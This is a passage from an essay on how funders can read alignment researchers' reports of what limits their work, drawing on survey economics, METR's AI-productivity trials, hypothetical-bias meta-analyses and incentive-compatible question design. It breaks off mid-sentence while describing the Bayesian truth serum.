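How much an obstacle holds an organisation back also depends on what the organisation could achieve if the obstacle were removed. In *Where are the Real Bottlenecks?*, Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright studied managers' answers to World Bank enterprise surveys of more than 20,000 firms in about 60 countries. Other researchers had often compared such answers with the firms' performance. If firms that complained about telephone service did worse, these researchers concluded that telephone service mattered, and they used the strength of the relationship to measure how much. Carlin and colleagues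 argue that this works only under very restrictive assumptions. They treat a manager's answer as a report of the obstacle's shadow price to that firm, which depends on the firm as well as on the quality of the telephone service.

Suppose a lab's output is its quality multiplied by the square root of its GPU-hours. Two labs have 10,000 GPU-hours each, but one has a quality of 1 and the other a quality of 2, so they produce 100 and 200 units. The marginal product of a GPU-hour is quality ÷ (2 × √GPU-hours), or 0.005 units at the weaker lab and 0.01 at the better one. If each director honestly reports this figure as the shadow price of compute, the better lab's director will complain twice as much about the same shortage. Giving either lab four times as many GPU-hours would double its output and halve its director's complaint. But someone who only compared the two labs would find the stronger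 complaint at the lab with the higher output, and might wrongly conclude that compute hardly matters.

Carlin and colleagues applied their method and found that telecommunications mattered less, and taxes more, than earlier work had suggested. The better lab's loud complaint is useful to a foundation choosing between the two labs, because that lab really would do more with the next GPU-hour. It is less useful to a foundation that wants to know which lab is worse supplied. Neither foundation can rely on it unless directors use the same scale when they complain, and nobody has checked whether directors of alignment labs do.

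### Misjudging what helps

Carlin and colleagues' approach assumes that managers know roughly what an obstacle costs them. But researchers may not even know which tools make them faster. METR tested this with AI coding assistants, which a funder might count as compute because labs are paying for access to models.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI. On average, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further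 off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

That slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) reports results from a larger trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part. The trial therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI helped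 most.

The developers may still misjudge their own speed, even if the tools no longer slow them down. In 2025, their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points after many hours with the tools. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had surveyed the same people it tested in a field experiment, so it's hard to say how large the error is today.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expected such a difference because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need.

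METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favoured the explanation that these staff knew about the earlier trial and had corrected for it, though they might have overcorrected or had different work. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been over-represented.

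The choice of survey question could determine whether a lab buys AI tools or hires staff. Tools that triple what each of ten researchers gets done are worth 20 extra researchers, but tools that make their work 40% more valuable are worth only four. In the second case, a lab that could hire five equally good people for the price of the tools would do better to hire them.

People make similar mistakes about other kinds of help. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared the effects of three American employment programmes, as measured in randomised experiments, with participants' own opinions of whether the programme had helped. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third, which they guess was due to a better-worded question.

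Participants seem to have relied on clues to judge whether a programme had helped them. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a paper on one of the programmes, the same three economists found that people's opinions were correlated with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards and how far their situation had improved. These clues are reasonable but can mislead, because the situation of someone who would have found a job anyway also improves. Similarly, a researcher who gets a large GPU grant and then has a good year will probably credit the GPUs. Thinking time leaves fewer clues, so researchers may well give it too little credit.

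In *Can Business Owners form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie asked entrepreneurs who had entered a Nigerian business-plan competition to estimate what would have happened if their result had gone the other way, which is closer to what a grant applicant has to answer. Winners had received about $50,000 each. The losers estimated fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, although this may have been easy because nearly all winners were running one. But they greatly overestimated how much the money would have helped their firms grow.

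If alignment researchers are like these entrepreneurs, they will overestimate the benefit of whichever resource they have just failed to get, which could be compute at one lab and a senior hire at another. Mistakes about AI tools skew requests more consistently in one direction, because a lab that expects too much of its tools will ask for too much compute and too few people.

### People and ideas that surveys miss

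CSET's list of published authors and people with AI jobs will usually miss a student who couldn't get enough compute to finish a publishable experiment and took a job in insurance. A shortage bad enough to drive people out of research can therefore look milder in a survey than one that only annoys those who stay.

Some researchers are surveyed only after they have escaped the problem. The more compute CSET's respondents used, the more likely they were to call it an important factor in leaving academia. An academic who moved to a company for its GPUs would count as an industry researcher and might now be fairly content with their compute. The academics who stayed would include a larger share of people who could manage without those GPUs. The two groups could therefore be about equally worried about future compute, as CSET found, even if a lack of it had pushed many people out of universities.

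Surveys of employed researchers tend to give the employer's view of talent shortages. An employer who can't fill a job reports a shortage of talent, while a rejected applicant, whom surveys usually leave out, might report a shortage of jobs or of people willing to supervise a beginner. One CSET respondent mentioned foreign students who do excellent doctoral work in the United States and then struggle to continue. Any survey of working alignment researchers will miss people who finish an AI safety fellowship and find no position. Some of them may not be good enough, as employers suspect, but others may lack only a mentor or a salary.

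A shortage of ideas can also go unreported because questionnaires often don't list it as an option. CSET's questions about changed or abandoned projects offered only shortages of compute, data and researchers as reasons. The 11 obstacles offered to the British firms included a lack of information on technology, but not a lack of anything worth developing.

Adding "ideas" to the list would help only a little. Researchers can see a queue for GPUs or an unfilled post, but one who lacks a better idea is usually busy working on a worse one. That work needs GPUs and people, so the researcher will sincerely name one of those as the obstacle. The researcher may not learn that the idea was the problem until a rival's paper appears two years later.

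Researchers find it easier to see that their field needs ideas than that their own projects do. More than half of CSET's respondents strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive AI progress over the next decade, and better algorithms require new ideas. Surveys that ask researchers only about their own projects will probably understate the need for ideas, and overstate the need for compute and staff to carry out the ideas researchers already have.

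### What researchers know better than funders

Self-reports are still useful to funders, because researchers know things about their own work that an outsider can't easily find out. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about how AI affected their speed, yet they had a good sense of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They had done hundreds of similar tasks and could compare them with one another, but they couldn't compare working with and without AI in the same way because they had never done the same task both ways.

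German employers show a similar mixture of knowledge and error in their complaints about hiring. These complaints have long puzzled economists, because a firm that can't find workers could offer higher pay. *Price Discovery in Labor Markets* (Friedrich and Zator, 2024) checked them against other survey answers and official employment records, and found that they reflected real difficulty in hiring. Firms that said a lack of suitable workers was holding them back had searched almost 30% longer for their last recruit and were 50 percentage points more likely to have failed to fill a post in the past year.

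The firms that complained were also growing faster than others, like the busy innovators in Britain. To test whether shortages themselves did harm, Friedrich and Zator measured how scarce each firm's kinds of workers were nationwide, which one firm's success could hardly affect. By this measure, firms more exposed to shortages grew more slowly. Firms with a one-standard-deviation greater exposure had employment growth 1.4 percentage points lower and sales growth the next year 1.2 points lower, a gap equal to about a quarter of average sales growth.

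But the firms were partly wrong about the cause. Those that complained had tended to pay less than others beforehand. A year after complaining, they were paying new recruits about 4% more than they usually did. Friedrich and Zator used pay rises from collective bargaining to estimate that 1% higher pay made a firm about half a percentage point less likely to complain. The firms were telling the truth when they said they couldn't find anyone, but some would have been more accurate to add "at this salary".

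Higher pay may help less in alignment research, because a lab that offers more for a senior researcher may only hire one away from another lab. Even so, a funder who is told that talent is the limit should ask what the lab offered and who turned it down. The lab's director can answer that from memory, without guessing how much more the lab would have achieved with another researcher.

The German firms also had less trouble recruiting for their core occupations than for jobs they seldom filled, and fewer candidates for the core occupations turned down the firm's first offer. Friedrich and Zator think this is because firms learn the going wage by hiring. If so, an alignment lab that recruits research engineers every few months is probably right when it says they are scarce, but it may know very little about the market for operations managers if it has only ever tried to hire one.

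## The gap between hypothetical and real choices

A researcher who knows the market well may still say one thing in a survey and do another when real money is at stake. Economists call the difference *hypothetical bias*. They have mostly studied it in *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. They usually write the bias as a ratio:

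hypothetical bias ratio = mean amount people say they would pay ÷ mean amount people pay when payment is real.

The ratio of stated to actual payments is 1 when people on average pay what they said they would, and 2 when they pay half that. The economist Jerry Hausman treats the gap between stated and actual payments as one reason to distrust contingent valuation altogether. A funder's narrower worry is that a computing cluster built to match researchers' stated demand might sit half idle.

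### Measuring the gap

The method needs something that people can buy on the spot. One experiment from 1995 used an electric juicer, with members of a church group as the possible buyers. In the simplest design, the experimenter randomly splits people into two groups. People in the first group say what they would pay for a juicer, knowing that they won't have to buy one. The second group gets the same description and question, but has to hand over the money and take the juicer home. If the first group names $30 on average and the second pays $20, the ratio of hypothetical to real payment is 1.5. Because the split is random, differences in taste are unlikely to explain a gap that size if the groups are large.

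The two groups must also answer in the same way. If one group bids in an auction while the other writes any number it likes on a form, the ratio mixes the effect of real payment with the effect of the auction.

In a well-known 1987 experiment, Dickie, Fisher and Gerking compared the values people gave for pints of strawberries in a hypothetical survey with those of people who could really buy them, and concluded that the two agreed. Harrison and Rutström later re-examined the data and got mixed results, with hypothetical values 58% higher on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues describe both readings in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. So economists could disagree about whether there was a gap even for a cheap, familiar good that people had really bought.

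Real payments aren't always a good measure of value either. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, points out that people asked for a real donation can hope that others will pay, so they may give less than the cause is worth to them. In a hypothetical appeal, they may promise too much because they want the fund to exist. Both habits raise the ratio of hypothetical to real payments, but only the second is a fault in the survey. Real payments for ordinary goods can also understate value, because people won't pay more than they think a shop would charge.

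Both problems apply to compute. A lab that hopes for free credits from a cloud company will pay little for GPU-hours it values highly, and no lab will pay an experimenter much more than the going cloud rate.

People can also understate how much they value something. Loomis and two colleagues found that the values deer and elk hunters stated were about 50% below those implied by how licence sales had responded to price. The hunters may have feared that a high answer would lead to a higher fee.

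### Why the published ratios differ

Several economists have combined the results of these experiments in *meta-analyses*. List and Gallet published the first large one in 2001 and estimated the overstatement at a factor of about three. Later estimates vary a good deal.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet (2001) | 29 | 58 | about 3 | – |
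| Murphy and colleagues (2005) | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu (2018) | 131 | 908 | about 2 | – |
| Kanya et al. (2019) | 50 | 159 | 3.2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues (2020) | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

The medians are much lower than the means because the gap was very large in a few experiments. In Murphy and colleagues' data, 70% of the ratios were below 2, but the largest was 25. The ten largest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the very large ratios and warned against simply discarding them.

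The estimated gap also depends on how the results are averaged. Murphy and colleagues' 2.60 is the mean of 83 ratios. Dividing the mean stated value ($26.55) by the mean real value ($11.69) in the same data gives a lower figure, about 2.3, because expensive goods then count for more. Kanya et al. (2019) got 3.2 as a simple average but 1.79 from a random-effects model, which gives more weight to precise comparisons.

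Some of the disagreement comes from which experiments the economists included. List and Gallet included eight comparisons of what people would *accept* to give something up, along with comparisons of what people would pay to get something. Two of the eight came from one study, and their ratios were at least 17 times the average of the others. That study used an auction for the real values and an open question for the hypothetical ones. Murphy and colleagues kept only experiments about paying that measured amounts in money and used the same method for real and hypothetical values, which left 28 of the 59 studies they had found.

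*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered far more experiments. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports Hu's comment that even a twofold gap might be too low. People who know that someone is watching may spend more in a classroom fitted out as a shop than they would in a real shop.

At the low end, Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by only 21% on average (a ratio of 1.21). The overstatement was larger for expensive products and speciality goods, and a GPU cluster is more like those than like everyday groceries.

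Economists long expected people to exaggerate more about public goods, such as a nature reserve, than about private goods they can take home. List and Gallet found this, as did Penn and Hu. Murphy and colleagues found it in only some of their models, and a 2017 meta-analysis by Foster and Burrows found the opposite. In the data that Atozou, Tamini and colleagues assembled for *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (2020), the median ratio was 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. A funder therefore has little reason to discount a lab's request for its own GPUs differently from a request for a cluster that everyone can share.

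### Remedies and where they fail

The best-known remedy is a *cheap talk* script. Before asking the question, the interviewer explains that people in past surveys said they would pay more than they actually paid, and asks respondents to answer as if they were spending their own money. According to Crane's account of Penn and Hu's results, such scripts cut the gap by 41%. If people say they would pay an average of $200 for something they would really pay $100 for, a reduction of that size lowers the average answer to $159.

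The results vary a lot between experiments. In the eight estimates Loomis lists, the script removed the gap in three, narrowed it in three, had no effect in one, and pushed stated values below real ones in one. The last result is easy to understand, since a respondent who was already being careful can't know how much to lower their answer.

Some experimenters have also found that cheap talk scripts work mainly on people who don't know the good well. A script might therefore have little effect on alignment researchers who rent GPUs every month, although they may also have less bias to remove.

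Another remedy is to ask respondents, after they answer, how sure they are, and to count only the confident ones as willing to pay. Penn and Hu found that this kind of follow-up removed 99% of the gap, but the analyst still has to decide how confident a respondent must be to count.

Suppose 60 out of 100 lab directors say they would pay $10,000 for a block of compute. On a ten-point scale, 40 of the 60 rate their certainty at 7 or more, and 25 rate it at 9 or more. If the analyst counts only the directors above a cut-off, estimated demand is 40% or 25%, depending on which cut-off is used. The analyst could find the right one by selling some blocks and counting the buyers, but a funder who had done that would have little need for the survey. The method also counts directors who are certain they would buy but wouldn't.

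Honesty oaths are newer. In the first test, laboratory participants signed a statement swearing "upon my honour" to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Loomis considers the results promising, especially when an oath is combined with cheap talk, and a later experiment found that an oath eliminated the bias among students. But an oath can only stop people from saying what they don't believe. It can't correct the forecast of a director who sincerely expects to run 50 large experiments next year and then runs 20.

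Loomis also describes asking people what *others* would pay. People like to look generous to an interviewer but tend to assume others are less generous, so their guesses about others can be closer to what they themselves would actually pay. This method eliminated the gap in two laboratory experiments. A foundation could ask each director what a similar lab would do with a compute grant, though directors may know little about how other labs work.

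Finally, an interviewer can tell people that their answers will affect a real decision. Penn and Hu found that this removed 95% of the gap. Loomis describes a survey in a Massachusetts community that was about to vote on a property tax to pay for open space and historic preservation. In the survey, 50.7% favoured the tax, and 53.5% voted for it. Among respondents who thought the survey would have consequences, 57.4% favoured it, which was also close to the result but no closer than the overall figure. A funder can truthfully tell researchers that their answers will affect its spending, but they may then give whatever answers they think will get them money, unless the procedure makes it in their interest to tell the truth.

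Overall, the remedies seem to help. Murphy and colleagues compared answers with and without a remedy in nine studies that had tried both. The mean ratio was 5.42 without a remedy and 1.59 with one, and the median fell from 2.66 to 1.18. These studies started with much larger gaps than usual, though, so a remedy would have less of a gap to correct in a typical survey. Atozou and colleagues, who also included more recent experiments, found a median of 1.58 without a remedy and 1.08 with one.

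### What a lab would really spend on compute

A funder can't use any of these ratios to correct the answer to "How much compute could you use?", because the question doesn't include a price. In the Cobb-Douglas example, more compute always raises output a little, so a director could honestly ask for as much as the funder will give.

CSET asked researchers what they would buy first if their project's budget doubled. This is a better question because choosing compute means putting off a hire. Murphy and colleagues found smaller gaps between hypothetical and real choices when people chose between options than when they named an amount, perhaps because the alternatives were in front of them. But respondents still don't have to act on their answers. A researcher can tick "hiring researchers" without writing a job advert, reading 80 applications or telling a colleague that the GPUs will have to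 wait.

Suppose a foundation asks a lab's director how many GPU-hours the lab would buy next year with its own unrestricted money at $2 an hour. The director says 60,000, which would cost $120,000. Dividing that answer by some of the published ratios of hypothetical to real amounts gives very different estimates of what the lab would actually buy.

| Ratio | Source | Real spending | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
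| 1.21 | Schmidt and Bijmolt, mean for consumer goods | $99,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.35 | Murphy and colleagues, median | $89,000 | 44,000 |
| 2.60 | Murphy and colleagues, mean | $46,000 | 23,000 |
| 3.2 | Kanya et al., mean | $37,500 | 19,000 |

If the foundation reserves 40,000 GPU-hours to sell to the lab at cost, the lab will want all of them at either of the two lower ratios, but more than half will go unsold at the highest. These three ratios are averages, and the smallest and largest ratios that Murphy and colleagues recorded, 0.76 and 25, would put the lab's real spending at about $158,000 and $4,800.

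A foundation choosing between compute and staff doesn't need the exact ratio as much. If the director also says that the lab would pay $90,000 for an engineer, dividing both amounts by the same ratio leaves compute ahead. The order changes only if the director exaggerates more about compute, with a ratio more than a third higher than the one for the engineer. For example, if the ratios were 2.6 for compute and 1.35 for the engineer, the lab would really pay about $46,000 for the compute and $67,000 for the engineer. Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers exaggerate more about one than the other.

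We can't apply any of these ratios to a lab with much confidence. The largest stated value in Murphy and colleagues' data was $301. They found that the ratio rose with the amount, from about 1.8 for a stated value of $7 to 2.6 for one of $27, and they fitted a curve to predict real payments from stated ones. For the lab's stated $120,000, that curve predicts real spending of more than $200,000. The curve was not meant for such sums, but the result illustrates how little we can learn about large purchases from experiments with small ones.

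Shoppers also spend their own money on things they will use themselves. A lab director spends an organisation's money, often under a finance officer's oversight, and may have already priced the same GPUs for a grant application. This could well make the director's answer more accurate than a shopper's. But the director also has to predict which experiments will work, who will be free to run them and what a GPU-hour will cost in nine months, whereas the shopper only has to know whether they want a juicer.

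Even with a perfect correction, the foundation would learn only what the lab would buy, not how much the purchase would help its research. The developers in METR's 2025 trial wrongly thought AI tools were speeding them up, so they could have correctly predicted what they would pay for those tools and still have paid too much.

### What professors would give up for a grant

Some economists have asked scientists about trade-offs with prices attached. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) uses a survey of professors at about 150 American universities with large research budgets. The survey ran from October 2022 to March 2023, and 3.3% of the 131,672 people invited completed it. The analysis covered 4,175 respondents. Respondents' grants and publications looked similar to those of other professors.

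Each professor imagined a donor offering two grants. The first lasted two to five years and was worth between $100,000 and $2 million. The second lasted six to ten years, and the professor had to say what amount would make it as good as the first. On average, the first grant was worth about $782,000 over 3.5 years, and the professors wanted about $607,000 over eight years to match it.

Myers and Tham fitted these answers to a Cobb-Douglas formula for the value of a grant, roughly size^0.77 × duration^0.23. It implies that the average professor would give up about $57,000, or 7% of a typical grant, to have one more year to spend the rest. Without the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time, the figure falls to about $34,000. By either estimate, professors cared much more about a grant's size than its duration.

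In another part of the survey, professors imagined receiving a grant of random size and said whether they would spend none, some or a lot of it on each of five things. Myers and Tham converted the answers into shares of the grant: 34% for other people's salaries, 21% for equipment, data and supplies, 18% each for travel and the professor's own salary, and 8% for the professor's own training. These shares are very rough, because a professor who ticked "some" for everything counts as spending as much on travel as on staff, which few laboratories do.

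The change with grant size is more informative. A grant 20 times as large lowered the share for other people's salaries by nearly four percentage points and raised the shares for the professor's own salary and training. Myers and Tham couldn't tell whether the professors expected trouble finding more staff or had too little time themselves to use a bigger team. If these professors told a funder they were limited by "talent", the funder would have to ask which of the two they meant.

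*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses answers from 4,003 of the professors to questions about trade-offs with their own salaries. The professors imagined that their university offered them an extra $250,000 or $1 million in guaranteed research funding over five years in return for a lower salary, and gave the lowest salary they would accept. They answered similar questions about having no administrative duties and about having 20 more hours of them a month.

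The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding. For the $250,000 offer, that comes to a pay cut of $5,000 a year. The median price for one hour less of administration was $68, which is what the median professor would give up for about $680 of research funding. This suggests that professors' time is scarce, although some of the $68 presumably reflects their dislike of administrative work, and they might not spend the whole hour on research.

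To check for careless answers, Bertolotti and colleagues also looked at what each professor would pay for fast internet at home. People who name high prices for everything would name one for this too, but the prices professors gave for internet and for research inputs were only weakly linked. The check is good at catching differences in how people exaggerate. If every professor doubled every answer, the link could be just as weak, so the check would find nothing wrong. The true median price of research funding would then be 5 cents on the dollar, but an hour of administration would still be worth about $680 of research funding.

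Myers and Tham acknowledge that they had to assume unpaid, hypothetical answers are informative about behaviour. Testing this assumption properly would be very expensive because the experimenters would have to give away real grants, and the median grant at these universities was worth $300,000 over three years.

Myers and Tham found one real programme to compare with the survey answers. In 2015, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began offering some researchers grants that were about 30% longer and 10–20% smaller in total. By Myers and Tham's formula, the average professor would accept a cut of only about 8% for that much extra time. Reactions were indeed mixed. Some researchers were glad of the stability, while others worried that they would have to lay people off. But the NIH also promised more flexibility and less paperwork, which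 the survey's imaginary donor did not, so a professor could sensibly have refused the donor's terms and accepted the NIH's.

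## Answers shaped to influence the funder

*Strategic answering* means choosing an answer for its expected effect on the funder's decision rather than its truth. A lab director might win a grant by answering a foundation's survey this way, whereas professors who answer questions about an imaginary donor gain nothing by misleading the economists. Strategic answering seldom requires an outright lie. A director who says "compute" when the lab mostly needs a supervisor may sincerely believe that more compute would help too.

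### How much an unbacked answer can convey

The director knows what limits the lab, and the foundation has the money. The director can give any answer with equal ease, and the foundation can't check it. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk*. (The cheap talk scripts in valuation surveys share little with it but the name.) Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a game in which someone with private information sends such a message to someone whose decision affects them both. They found that the message conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge.

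Suppose a lab's true need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The foundation wants to give exactly what the lab needs, but the lab wants 10,000 more than that, since the foundation is paying. Each side dislikes a grant above its preferred amount as much as one equally far below it. If the foundation believed the lab's figures, the lab would add 10,000 to its true need. The foundation would learn to subtract 10,000, the lab would start adding 20,000, and soon the foundation could learn nothing from the figures.

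Crawford and Sobel proved that when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reports only a range. In this example, the lab can credibly say "low" if it needs less than 30,000, or "high" if it needs more. The foundation then gives the middle of the reported range, which is 15,000 or 65,000. A lab that needs exactly 30,000 would like 40,000, and both grants are 25,000 away from that, so it has no preference between them. Labs that need less prefer the small grant and labs that need more prefer the large one, so none has a reason to misreport.

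If the lab wanted only 2,000 GPU-hours more than the foundation wanted to give it, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted 25,000 more, it could convey nothing credibly, and the foundation might as well give every lab 50,000. The vagueness also hurts labs. With two ranges, a lab that needs 25,000 GPU-hours gets only 15,000, because the foundation can't believe anything more precise.

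### Naming whatever is easiest to get

Funders more often ask which resource a lab lacks than how much it needs. The best answer for the researcher then depends on her chance of getting each resource as well as its value. Suppose a hire is worth 100 to her and a compute grant is worth 40. She can name only one, and her answer decides which fund considers her. The compute fund accepts 60% of applicants and the hiring fund accepts 10%. Naming compute has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 = 24, while truthfully naming the hire has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

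| Compute fund accepts | Hiring fund accepts | Value of naming compute | Value of naming a hire | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 24 | 10 | Compute |
| 60% | 24% | 24 | 24 | Either |
| 60% | 40% | 24 | 40 | Hire |
| 20% | 10% | 8 | 10 | Hire |

A hire is worth 2.5 times as much to the researcher as compute, so she does better by answering honestly unless the compute fund's acceptance rate is more than 2.5 times the hiring fund's. If the two funds are about equally selective, she has no incentive to misreport, even if both are very selective.

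Acceptance rates also change as researchers respond to them. Suppose 200 researchers all have these same values, and the foundation offers 60 compute grants and 10 hiring grants. If half the researchers name each resource, the acceptance rates are 60% and 10%, and people will switch to compute. They stop switching when about 141 name compute and 59 name a hire, because either answer is then worth about 17. The foundation would find that 70% of researchers name compute, although all of them need a hire more than compute, because the tally mostly reflects what the foundation already offers. If the foundation then moved money from hiring to compute, even more researchers would name compute the next year.

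Researchers rarely know acceptance rates exactly, but funders give hints. When Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect a high bar for conceptual work, it gave anyone who was short of ideas a reason to name something else as the limit on their research.

### When the truth is the best answer

A question is *incentive compatible* if answering truthfully serves the respondent best. In 2007 Carson and Groves published a theory of which survey questions have this property, and expanded on it in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions Commentary and Extensions* (2010). They first ask whether a question is *consequential*, meaning that respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If it isn't, every answer has the same effect on respondents, so they have no economic incentive to lie or to tell the truth.

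Carson and Groves dismiss most experiments on hypothetical bias because the participants knew their answers would change nothing. If they are right, the ratios from those experiments are weak evidence about a survey that a foundation will act on. This is only partly reassuring, because people who expect their answers to matter have a reason to give whichever answer helps them.

*Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) identifies four conditions in Carson and Groves' work that together make the truth the best answer when a single proposal would affect everyone, such as a public project paid for by a tax. The conditions are that respondents care about the outcome, the authority can make them pay, they vote yes or no on one project, and more yes votes sometimes make the project more likely but never less likely. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) adds that the offer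 must be take-it-or-leave-it, with no effect on later offers.

The proof is short. A respondent who switches from a true answer to a false one changes their expected benefit by

change in the project's probability × (value with the project − value without it).

Suppose a foundation asks labs whether it should build a shared cluster and charge each of them $20,000. A lab that would get $30,000 of value from the cluster would gain $10,000 after the charge, so a false "no" that cuts the probability of building it by two percentage points costs the lab an expected 0.02 × $10,000 = $200. A lab that would get only $15,000 of value would lose $5,000, so a false "yes" that raises the probability by the same amount costs it an expected $100. A lab with less influence loses less by answering falsely, but it never gains, however the other labs vote.

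The question "What is your main bottleneck?" meets the condition that respondents care, and perhaps the condition that they expect to have some influence, but it fails most of the others. Respondents don't have to pay for what they name. Carson points out that people who can decide later whether to buy a new product should sound keen now, so that a company will offer it. If the product is already on sale, they should sound reluctant, to bring the price down. A lab could praise a planned cluster and complain about the cost of the one it already uses. This might partly explain why so many of CSET's respondents wanted the government to provide compute, though most of them could have been sincere.

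The question also offers more than two answers. Suppose a researcher most needs time to develop ideas, then staff, then compute. If she expects few others to say "ideas" and thinks "talent" and "compute" will be close, her best answer is "talent", for the same reason that supporters of a small party may vote for a larger one. Carson and Groves show that respondents may still answer truthfully if they have no idea what others will say. Alignment researchers usually have some idea, because they read one another's surveys.

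Respondents may also shape their answers to influence what the funder does. A director who needs a senior supervisor might say "money" instead of "talent", expecting that "talent" would lead the foundation to pay for another fellowship for beginners. A lab that has enough compute may be reluctant to say so, for fear of being refused if it later needs more.

A foundation could instead ask a lab, "Would you take 25,000 GPU-hours in place of $50,000 of your grant?" and then do what the lab chooses. The lab would have little reason to misreport its preference, as long as it doesn't expect a better offer after refusing. But the foundation would learn only whether the lab values the compute at more or less than $50,000. Carson and Groves warn that yes-or-no questions need large samples for this reason, and there may be too few alignment labs for that.

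### Paying for trees in Quebec

In 2009 Vossler and colleagues tested how much it matters whether people believe their answers will count. They recruited 220 people in Quebec City to vote on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. Each project would cost the participant between C$10 and C$75. In three of the four groups, participants might really have to pay.

In the group with the clearest rules, the experimenters rolled dice to choose one project and to draw a number from 0 to 99. If the percentage of yes votes was at least as high as that number, everyone paid and the project went ahead. Every extra yes vote raised the project's chance of going ahead, whereas in a majority vote one more yes usually changes nothing. The fourth group paid nothing, but the experimenters told all the groups that policymakers would see the results.

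People in the group with the clearest rules would pay an average of C$45.05 for a typical project. The estimate for the group that didn't pay was C$59.63, or 32% more. But Vossler and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the paying groups when they kept only the people in the non-paying group who thought public authorities would give their answers more than weak consideration.

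Only 30 of the 55 people in the non-paying group held that belief, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gap. The experimenters also didn't assign the belief at random, and people who trust the authorities may differ in other ways. But Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, also got results consistent with the theory in a field experiment on a single yes-or-no vote. Carson and Groves also describe a Rhode Island survey about water supply in which 48% favoured paying $250, close to the 46% who did so in the later binding vote.

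Vossler and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for hotly debated topics or for questions with three or more options. A survey on what alignment research lacks would involve both. Participants in the tree-planting study also had little to gain by distorting their answers, while a lab may have a year's salaries at stake.

A funder can't always convince researchers that a survey matters by telling them so. Zawojska (2019) compared four studies of scripts meant to create this belief. Two suggested that scripts can't create it, or probably can't, one suggested that they can to some extent, and one suggested that they can. People may also believe that their answers count but doubt that the project will deliver. Sun and Vásquez, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, argue that such people rationally understate what they would pay. A lab that expects a promised cluster to open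 two years late might do the same.

### Procedures that reward the truth

Economists have tried to design procedures that reward honest answers. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, from 1964, does this for questions about how much someone would pay. For example, a lab writes down the most it would pay for a block of GPU-hours, and a foundation then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the lab's figure, the lab must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise it can't buy.

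Suppose the block is worth $30,000 to the lab. Writing $40,000 instead of $30,000 changes the outcome only if the price falls between the two, and then the lab pays more than the block is worth. Writing $20,000 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $20,000 and $30,000, and then the lab misses the chance to buy the block for less than it is worth. So the lab should write $30,000.

The foundation has to be willing to sell the compute and to turn away a keen buyer after an unlucky draw. Carson and Groves doubt that people answering a survey would believe this, because it seems odd to collect information and then let a random number decide. A lab might reasonably suspect that the foundation will use its answer to set next year's price. The lab's answer also depends on what it can afford, so a poor lab may write a low figure for compute it badly needs.

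Matched funding is easier to explain. If the foundation adds a dollar to each dollar that a lab spends on either compute or staff, a lab with $50,000 of its own can get $100,000 of whichever it prefers. A lab that chooses compute then gives up money it could have spent on salaries. But the foundation must match both at the same rate, or it will recreate the problem of unequal acceptance rates. Labs with no spare money can't take part. Others may claim the match for things they would have bought anyway, so the total can overstate new demand.

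Neither procedure works for a question of opinion, such as what limits the field as a whole. For questions whose answers nobody can check, Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what percentage of people will give each answer. The organisers pay them partly for accurate predictions and partly for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. This second part of the score is

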